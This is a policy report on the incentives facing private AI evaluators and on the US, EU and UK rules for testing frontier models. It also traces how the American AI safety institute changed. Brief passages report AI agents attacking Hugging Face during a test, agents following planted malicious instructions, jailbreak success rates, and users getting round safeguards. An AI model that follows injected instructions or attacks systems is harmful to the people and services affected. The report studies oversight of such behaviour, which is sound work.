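Moody's and S&P dominated corporate bond ratings until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares those industries. Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less well. In one calculation, companies rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated safer if Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely if it was large.

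Issuers couldn't have caused this by shopping for a friendly agency, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that agencies invest in accuracy to protect their reputations, which bring in future profits. Competition shrinks those profits, so a good reputation is worth less. The danger is greater when mistakes take years to show, as they can with corporate bonds, many of which fall due ten or even 20 years after they are issued.

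However, Fitch did not choose its industries at random, and the result is disputed. Becker and Milbourn tried to correct for this by predicting Fitch's growth from its position in 1995. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries. Their result doesn't directly address the finding about defaults, though the same differences could have affected that too.

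Becker and Milbourn also cite cases in which competition helped. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market, and competition seems to improve the work of share analysts. Analysts make short-term predictions, and the investors who use their research pay them indirectly. Some AI evaluations also get quick feedback, because users often find a way round a model's safeguards soon after release. Other findings, such as that a model won't help with a biological attack, may go untested for years.

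In New York, private garages check whether cars meet emissions limits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages. The price of a test was fixed, so garages couldn't undercut one another, but passing a car might bring its owner back for expensive repairs. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages were more lenient than established ones, probably because they had few regular customers.

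Bennett and colleagues found that competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to fake. An inspector could pass a pre-1996 car by testing a cleaner car in its place. For newer cars, the inspector read a fault record from the car's own computer.

Testers decide how long to keep trying and which tools to give the model, so an evaluator who wants to please a client can stop early without writing anything false in the report. A published minimum, such as a set number of days of expert testing, would leave less room for this, although a minimum written for last year's models might be too low for newer ones.

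A frontier evaluator also has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one is far more serious than it is for a garage, which has many customers and loses only one when it fails a car. But skilled evaluators are scarce, and a developer that dismissed a respected one would have trouble replacing it quietly.

### Scholl's critique of licensed verifiers

In July 2026, *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy researcher Keller Scholl, used the history of credit ratings to argue against Fathom's proposal for licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). Scholl expects developers to choose whichever licensed IVO is fastest and cheapest. An IVO that tests beyond the legal minimum takes more of its client's time and money, and the client can go elsewhere. Before the 2008 crisis, banks that packaged loans into securities likewise shopped around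 among credit-rating agencies. The agencies had official recognition, as licensed IVOs would. Refusing a bank's business lost them market share at once, while any penalty for a bad rating was likely to come years later and be too small to threaten them.

Customers may not correct the problem either. If an AI disaster would mostly hurt other people, a buyer may prefer a system with more features from a lightly tested developer. People buying a building, by contrast, want a strict fire code because they could die in a fire.

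Private AI assurance is more like rating packaged loans than rating corporate bonds. An agency can rate a large company from its public accounts without permission. Banks could avoid an unwelcome rating of packaged loans by withholding details of the loans. AI developers have similar control before a release, since outsiders can't test a model they don't have.

Supporters of IVOs had already published answers to most of this. Hadfield and Freedman would let the IVO, rather than the developer, design and run the tests. Governments could revoke its licence if it misled them about its methods, lost its independence or let its tests go out of date. In Hadfield and Clark's version, private regulators would also be judged by whether they achieve the outcomes the government has set. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* describes the hope that competition will start a "race to the top".

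The Gujarat experiment suggests that the power to revoke licences may not be enough. The state could already withdraw an auditor's certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors lied anyway, because hardly anyone checked their work. A government that licensed IVOs would have to detect bad tests before it could punish the IVOs responsible. Judging IVOs by outcomes avoids this problem for frequent harms such as payment fraud, but not for rare catastrophes.

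Reputation can't yet do much to keep paid evaluators honest either. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Rumman Chowdhury, who heads another evaluation company, says being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present. Fathom's proposals include conflict-of-interest rules and accreditation for the firms, so it doesn't expect the market alone to sort good evaluators from bad ones.

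Scholl goes too far in suggesting that such a market can never put safety first. American manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that test their electrical equipment, and this has worked tolerably well for decades, helped by published tests and federal audits. His argument is much stronger for frontier AI, where the tests are new and each evaluator partly devises its own.

Governments that license IVOs would also have to decide how many to allow. Becker and Milbourn think reputation works best with only modest competition, which favours licensing only a few. But a regulator can't easily shut down a bad tester if no other can replace it, as the near-monopoly in English forensic science shows.

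### Pressure on AI evaluators

There is little evidence from AI itself. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The remark is second-hand and comes from someone arguing for regulation, but it is also what one would expect given the incentives.

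METR takes no payment from AI companies, only free use of their products, so it can publish unwelcome findings without losing fees. But it could still lose access to the next model, which might be worse for an evaluator whose reputation depends on testing new models.

A common definition of independence also covers more than payment. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines a third-party assurer as one with no contractual relationship with the company under review, and a second-party assurer as one with such a relationship, but adds that the line is often unclear in practice. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, so on a strict reading even its unpaid test was second-party work.

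Evaluators can have conflicts of interest even if their employer has none. One who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell, and one who hopes to work there may not want to offend it. These conflicts could also affect public testers, many of whom come from the same small labour market.

AISI charges developers nothing and British taxpayers pay its staff, but it needs developers to keep giving it access. Both AISI and METR have still published unfavourable findings. AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run of its hardest hacking simulation, and METR helped write a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. These reports show that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still embarrass it, but they don't reveal what evaluators decided to leave out.

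Researchers could measure the problem by adapting the Gujarat design. They would give copies of the same model to evaluators chosen by the developer and to others picked at random, with equal time and access, and compare what each group found. They could also plant a weakness in the model, so that they knew of at least one the evaluators should find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that recommends a similar test, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

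### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Pressure that remains | Role of a public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Fear of losing a client's fees | The developer still controls access | Optional at first; needed to make payment compulsory |
| Random assignment | Developers choosing lenient evaluators | A developer can refuse the one it is assigned | Needed unless every developer agrees to the draw |
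| Publication rights | Developers suppressing findings | Evaluators may soften findings to keep access | None while the contract lasts |
| Several evaluators with equal access | Reliance on one favoured evaluator | The developer can limit access for all of them | None if access is voluntary |
| Public back-checks | Careless or dishonest testing | Both teams may miss the same flaw | Needed to get access and punish bad work |

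A pooled fund would collect money from developers, then choose and pay the evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million from a single company is more than METR spent in 2024. A levy on capital spending would undercharge developers that rent their computers, so a levy on total computing costs might be fairer.

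Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding. But a voluntary fund would still depend on its largest contributors, and an evaluator might worry that one of them would leave after a damaging report. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A nonprofit could expel a company that retaliated, but only a government could fine it.

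Scholl objects that assigning evaluators at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve IVOs' tests. In the second year in Gujarat, auditors couldn't compete for factories, but they could earn more by being accurate. An AI fund might address Scholl's objection similarly, by paying a bonus to evaluators who found planted weaknesses, or flaws that other teams had missed. The fund would have to draw evaluators from the right speciality, since a biology group can't replace a team of hackers.

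In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for two of the other remedies: full editorial control for evaluators, and access for several groups equal to that of developers' own safety staff. METR's terms at Anthropic give it much of that editorial control. Publication also lets other specialists judge whether a test was any good.

Giving several evaluators equal access makes leniency riskier for each of them, because another may find what a lenient one missed. But Moody's and S&P both rated almost every corporate bond, and Becker and Milbourn still found signs of inflated ratings. Leniency would be riskier for AI evaluators if they published their methods and results within weeks, while readers could still compare them on the same model.

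Developers may not offer this access voluntarily. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* suggests that pressure from customers and the public might persuade them, but that more direct government action may be necessary. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

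Back-checks, in which someone else repeats an auditor's measurements, have the best evidence behind them, though they were tested only as part of the Gujarat package. The public body doesn't have to do all the testing itself, since in Gujarat engineering colleges repeated the measurements. The colleges audited a different class of factory, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. AISI and CAISI would have a similar advantage over private evaluators in checking others' work, because they don't compete for fees and so have no reason to discredit a rival.

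Repeating private audits would be expensive but feasible. Suppose private firms carried out 30 limited audits of frontier developers a year and CAISSI repeated a fifth of them, as in Gujarat. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, the six repeats would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million, or 18 to 36 per cent of CAISSI's current $10 million in funding. Deeper audits would cost more.

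The strongest of these remedies make private findings more trustworthy by giving a public body more work. This counts against the idea that public and private evaluation are natural rivals. If a government cut its institute because private auditors were available, it would lose the staff best placed to check the quality of those auditors' work.

A developer may prefer a private report that nobody checks, because it is cheaper and less risky than one whose tests AISI might repeat. The White House Accord allows signatories to stop at the unchecked report. AISI and CAISSI test only with the developer's agreement, so a company that had hired a lenient auditor could refuse the tests that would reveal the leniency.

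## What laws and bills assign to public bodies and to private verifiers

A legislature could end developers' freedom to refuse tests by AISI or CAISI, or it could require companies to hire private auditors and leave the institutes as they are. A law can make a public body a tester, which examines models itself; a licensor, which decides which private firms may examine them; or an enforcer, which punishes companies that break the rules. One body may have all of these roles or none.

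### Private verifiers under a federal licence

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires two kinds of private check:

- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Every year it must hire a third party to audit whether it followed its own safety framework. The auditor needs no licence, but its fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
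- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed private verifier (IVO), which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time.

A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could therefore pass its yearly audit and still get a bad report from its IVO.

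A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Applicants would submit a plan of their tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of it adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its warning.

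This is close to the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill, and Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it for not writing detailed technical standards into law.

The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, for example the risk that it helps someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Congress would set this standard, which partly answers the objection that companies shouldn't decide how much danger the public accepts. But a private firm, the IVO, would weigh the benefits against the risk for each developer. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether faster drug research justifies a slightly higher chance of a pandemic.

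The FRONTIER Act gives the IVO a right of access to a developer's records, staff and systems, but does not expressly let the government test models. The Under Secretary can read the IVO's full report and supporting materials, and can order another assessment to reproduce a finding. A licensed IVO would carry out that assessment too, and the bill doesn't require it to be a different IVO.

The government's strongest power is to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer must respond to its IVO's recommendations. The bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting them, although later regulations might. Fathom wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses earlier.

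The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one mistake could lead to claims far larger than their assets. But the immunity removes a reason to be careful. The main penalty left for an IVO would be losing its licence, a threat that did little to keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

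### The public institute in a separate bill

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, gave CAISSI a much larger role. The institute would have certified the IVOs and received their audits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the institute would also have evaluated AI systems itself, with an authorised budget of $100 million a year for three years.

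The FRONTIER Act never mentions the institute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's job in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorises no budget for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge only very limited fees, yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main regulations. The post describes this as part of a pattern of sidelining the institute.

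Committee boundaries may partly explain why the institute is in a separate bill. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split their draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee in charge of its subject. The House science committee approved the bill covering the institute, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, in June.

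That bill would write the institute into law under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre could evaluate American and foreign models and sign voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators for classified and unclassified tests. It could not make or enforce rules. The text sent to the committee would let the centre hire at most 15 technical experts on special pay, and would end its legal mandate after five years.

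Under the same text, no federal, state or local government could regulate a company's related activities using information the company gave the centre. Developers would probably share more as a result. But if Congress passed both bills, the Commerce Department would have one office that tests models and another that supervises the IVOs. The testers might then be unable to warn the supervisors about a weakness they found in a developer's confidential records.

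### After the change of control in Congress

None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena. At the time, Obernolte hoped that the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and that the House could vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

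Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Trahan published an outline on 19 November, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

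The outline may not become law either. Trump remains president, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Other members of Congress want government to do more itself. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, access to certain models before releasing them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.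 Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

If the government missed the deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed NSA would then let models through untested, despite having the legal right to test them all.

A bill from Democrat Ted Lieu would make the Department of Homeland Security an enforcer with the power to order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. It covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so an incident like it could fall outside the bill. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing and auditing.

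### State laws and the attempt to override them

Several states already have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek fines. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, but neither law makes the state responsible for testing AI systems.

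California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in 2026, concern private AI assurers. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment helps clients identify auditors but doesn't show whether their tests are good.

SB 813 originally called for the attorney general to recognise private bodies that would certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some claims for injury or property damage, whereas the FRONTIER Act's immunity covers only the verifier. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group was due to report in November 2026 and could recommend further changes.

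As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets. Illinois would lose its annual audits, although the federal bill would require similar ones.

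The clause would also prevent a state from requiring developers to give an outside evaluator access to their models for tests of catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not give its own version of AISI a right to run such tests. The bill does not create that right for a federal body either.

The plan's pre-emption of state law has been unpopular. In June, more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove it from the earlier draft (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). A year before, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a much broader ten-year pause on state AI laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

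### The European Commission's right to test

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office has a right that AISI and CAISI lack to evaluate general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

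The Commission can demand access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to test the model on its behalf, so a private firm could do the work without the developer choosing or paying it. This would help with the tester shortage that Founders Pledge described, though the Commission would still need staff who could choose the experts and judge their findings.

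The Commission can choose whether to use this power. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models themselves, but it doesn't require a public body to test them before release.

Outside evaluators get their role mainly from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. They then have to allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage leads to less outside testing, and no public body has to do the testing instead.

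For some finished products, the Act relies on notified bodies instead. A company that sells a high-risk biometric system must use one unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards, in which case it can do the assessment itself. Companies can also do their own assessments for most other sensitive uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. National authorities monitor the notified bodies and can withdraw their designation.

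The Act makes an exception for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, with a public market surveillance authority taking the place of the private notified body. The EU thus relies on private assessors for commercial products and on public ones where a mistake could help the state detain or deport someone.

### Britain's institute without a statute

Since AISI has no founding statute, ministers could reorganise or close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

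Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. Two years later neither change had happened. A private member's bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes would instead create an AI Authority to accredit independent auditors, and would require companies that develop or use AI to let those auditors examine them.

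Kyle's plan would have required companies to accept testing by AISI. Holmes's bill would let a company refuse that testing and still satisfy the law with a private audit.

### The roles compared

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the model or company | Role of the public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; lapses in January 2027 if not passed | Private auditors and licensed IVOs | Licensor and enforcer |
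| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by a committee; lapses in January 2027 if not passed | The federal institute, if the company agrees | Tester |
| American AI Security Act | In committee; lapses in January 2027 if not passed | The NSA, before release | Tester with power over release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; annual audits from 2028 | Private auditors | None as tester |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | Private auditors | Registrar of auditors, in the 2025 version |
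| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission powers since August 2026 | The developer, usually outside evaluators if it signed the Code, and the Commission if it chooses | Tester and enforcer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk biometric systems | Duties from December 2027 | A notified body or the provider; a public authority for police and migration uses | Licensor and enforcer, and sometimes assessor |
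| United Kingdom | No statute | AISI, if the company agrees | Tester |

The American bills separate roles that the EU combines. None of the American proposals in the table makes one public body responsible for testing models, licensing private verifiers and punishing developers.

### One model under American and European rules

Suppose a very large American developer trains a model called Heron with 10²⁷ operations and wants to sell it in the United States and the EU. Suppose also that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and that its first deadlines are over. In the United States, Heron would go through these steps:

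1. During training, the IVO can examine the developer's records, staff and systems. The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of models about every three months. Public testing is absent.
2. Before release, the developer can offer Heron to CAISSI. An executive order of June 2026 also calls for a voluntary arrangement in which the government gets access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. Public testing is optional.
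3. On release, the developer publishes a report on Heron's uses, limits and risk assessments. It doesn't have to wait for its IVO to examine the model first. Public testing is absent.
4. Within six months of its last report, the IVO reports again. The Under Secretary can read its working papers and order another private assessment. Public testing is still absent.
5. If the IVO decides that Heron presents an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A longer suspension needs a written finding, and if the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the government must apply them first. Only here might the bill require something like a public test.

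In the EU, the same model would take a different path:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that Heron will pass 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. Public testing is absent.
2. Before release, the developer tests Heron itself. If it signed the Code, it normally brings in outside evaluators too. The law doesn't require a public test.
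3. By the time of release, a developer that signed the Code normally gives the AI Office a report on Heron's risks and safeguards. It needs no approval.
4. If the Office later doubts the report or suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to Heron and test it. Public testing is optional for the Office, but the developer can't refuse.
5. If the Commission wants to order the developer to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation by the Office or its appointed experts must first have raised a serious and substantiated concern. A public evaluation is then required.

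Heron could reach the public under either regime without any government having tested it. The main difference is that, after release, the Commission can insist on a test, while the American Under Secretary can only order a private one. If the NSA bill also became law, release in the United States would normally require a government test.

### Expertise or paperwork

A law that requires private audits can increase a government's need for experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an applicant's hacking tests were good enough to justify a licence, and later whether new technology had made them obsolete. An official who had never tried to make a model misbehave would struggle with both decisions. The bill lets the Under Secretary set up expert panels for licensing decisions. These would help, but their members might come from the same small group of people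 who work for developers and IVOs.

Much less could also satisfy the law. If six companies counted as very large developers, the Under Secretary would receive at least 54 documents a year, or about one a week: 12 assessment reports from the IVOs, and 12 responses, 24 summaries of internal risks and six audits from the companies. A small office could check that each document had arrived on time, carried the right signature and disclosed any conflicts of interest. The office would appear busy and well informed, but its staff might know as little about what the reports left out as the FAA's staff did with MCAS.

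This outcome is more likely because the office has no authorised budget and can more easily afford to read reports than to repeat tests. The European rules give the Commission a stronger reason to pay for testing, because it can't order a developer to reduce a systemic risk until an evaluation has supported its concern. But an agency that lacks testers can instead use that power rarely.

Congress could connect the two American bills with fairly small amendments. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If Congress let CAISSI carry out some of these assessments, with the same access as the IVO, every IVO would know that a public team might repeat its work. Congress would also have to add an exception to the confidentiality clause in the science committee's bill so that CAISSI could report its findings to the Under Secretary.

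## Which pattern of gradual change fits the American, British and European bodies

No statute sets out CAISI's tasks, so the executive branch can change them without asking Congress, and it has done so several times since January 2025. In 2026 it also removed one director and stopped the institute's public reports. The British and European bodies dealt with the same developers and many of the same private evaluators, but their histories are different.

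### CAISSI since January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, first came close to losing its staff by accident. On President Trump's first day back in office, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, a group that includes most recent hires. Nearly everyone at the institute was on probation, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The personnel office later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived.

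Members of Congress from both parties then pressed for a change of purpose. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to have the institute study Chinese AI, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute to Counter China's Growing AI Threat*. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek's release of its R1 model as a warning. The administration relaunched the institute about a week later, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the institute to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

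NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

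These are useful safety findings, and producing them required the same skills as testing American models. But the institute also measured how often models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the report as proof that "American AI dominates". The evaluation showed how far DeepSeek trailed its American rivals but provided much less evidence about whether the next American model would be safe to release.

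In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director, but he left after four days. The White House, which was in a dispute with Anthropic, had him resign after realising that he had worked there, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him. CNA reported that, at about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

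On 5 May the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Less than a week later the announcement was gone from the department's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order on testing, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

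Trump signed the order on 2 June. By the following week, Cairncross and other officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal's reporters linked the halt to growing worry about national security after Anthropic's Mythos proved able to carry out cyberattacks. Their sources also described a struggle for control, in which some officials believed Cairncross wanted more say over testing and complained that the order gave a new group work CAISSI was already doing.

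CAISI kept testing models but had little influence on decisions. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's newest models days before the government restricted access to them in June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that its findings barely affected that decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers. That month, a White House memo on national security left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

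Fall resigned later in July, and the administration did not say why. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would show new models to the government before release. The White House finished it on time, at the start of August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror tests already under way. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing that day. CBS News reported that the White House still had not published the framework more than a month later. Without the text, outsiders could not tell what the government had promised to test.

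The plan to move three senior CAISSI officials followed in October. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

### Closer to decisions, further from the public

Critics think the move will politicise the institute. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such decisions in public. Others told the AP that working closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps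 more money.

The defenders are right that CAISSI had a problem. In June it tested a model that the government was about to restrict, but officials made that decision mostly without its advice. If CAISSI's staff now work with those officials every day, its findings may have more influence.

But an institute can be close to its government and still publish. Transformer reports that Jade Leung is both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and that AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director in September 2025. AISI nevertheless published the results of its hardest hacking simulation in December 2026. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a successful attack could help a criminal, but a public report can give success rates and costs without describing the method. The CAISSI halt applied to its model assessments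 in general and had lasted five months by early November.

CAISSI had not received the extra money by then either. Its regular allocation had not grown, although a separate federal loan of $10 million over two years had brought its 2026 funds to about $15 million.

### Conversion at CAISSI, and some drift

CAISI's record fits conversion better than drift, because officials deliberately redirected an existing body twice. In 2025 they added competition with China to its purposes. In 2026 they ordered it to stop publishing and left it to inform the executive branch. If it had only drifted, it would have kept its tasks and its readers while its tests covered a shrinking share of what mattered.

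Mahoney and Thelen's table also predicts conversion, because vetoes are weak and discretion is wide. No law protects CAISI, and its mandate to advance AI standards and security can cover almost anything. Hacker's table predicts formal revision or elimination under similar conditions. The two renamings could count as formal revision, so the case doesn't show which table is better.

The American institute's conversion is incomplete. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under President Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, was still its head of AI safety. The institute's formal duties still cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.

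CAISI also shows signs of drift. Developers increasingly sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor told Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely they behave. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made while booking. Checking every step takes more work, but CAISI's budget has grown little. It is hard to say how far its coverage has fallen because it no longer publishes the reports that would show this.

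The administration has meanwhile placed other bodies around CAISSI, which resembles layering. Gold Eagle and the president's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates AI policy, could take over some of CAISSI's influence. A new NIST testing programme is less of a threat. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), so it overlaps little with tests for dangerous abilities.

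Conversion is therefore the main pattern at CAISI (high confidence). Drift has likely also reduced its coverage (moderate confidence).

### AISI's narrower remit

Britain also changed its institute's purpose. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its original plan had listed biased outputs and effects on democracy as subjects it might evaluate.

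This was conversion on a small scale. Severe risks had been the institute's priority from the start, so it gave up a secondary subject and kept its main one. It also kept publishing. The government does not seem to have been leaving bias to the private assurers who sell bias audits. Ministers explained the change by the need to focus on security and crime, and AISI had never checked ordinary products such as hiring software, which are what most buyers of bias audits want examined.

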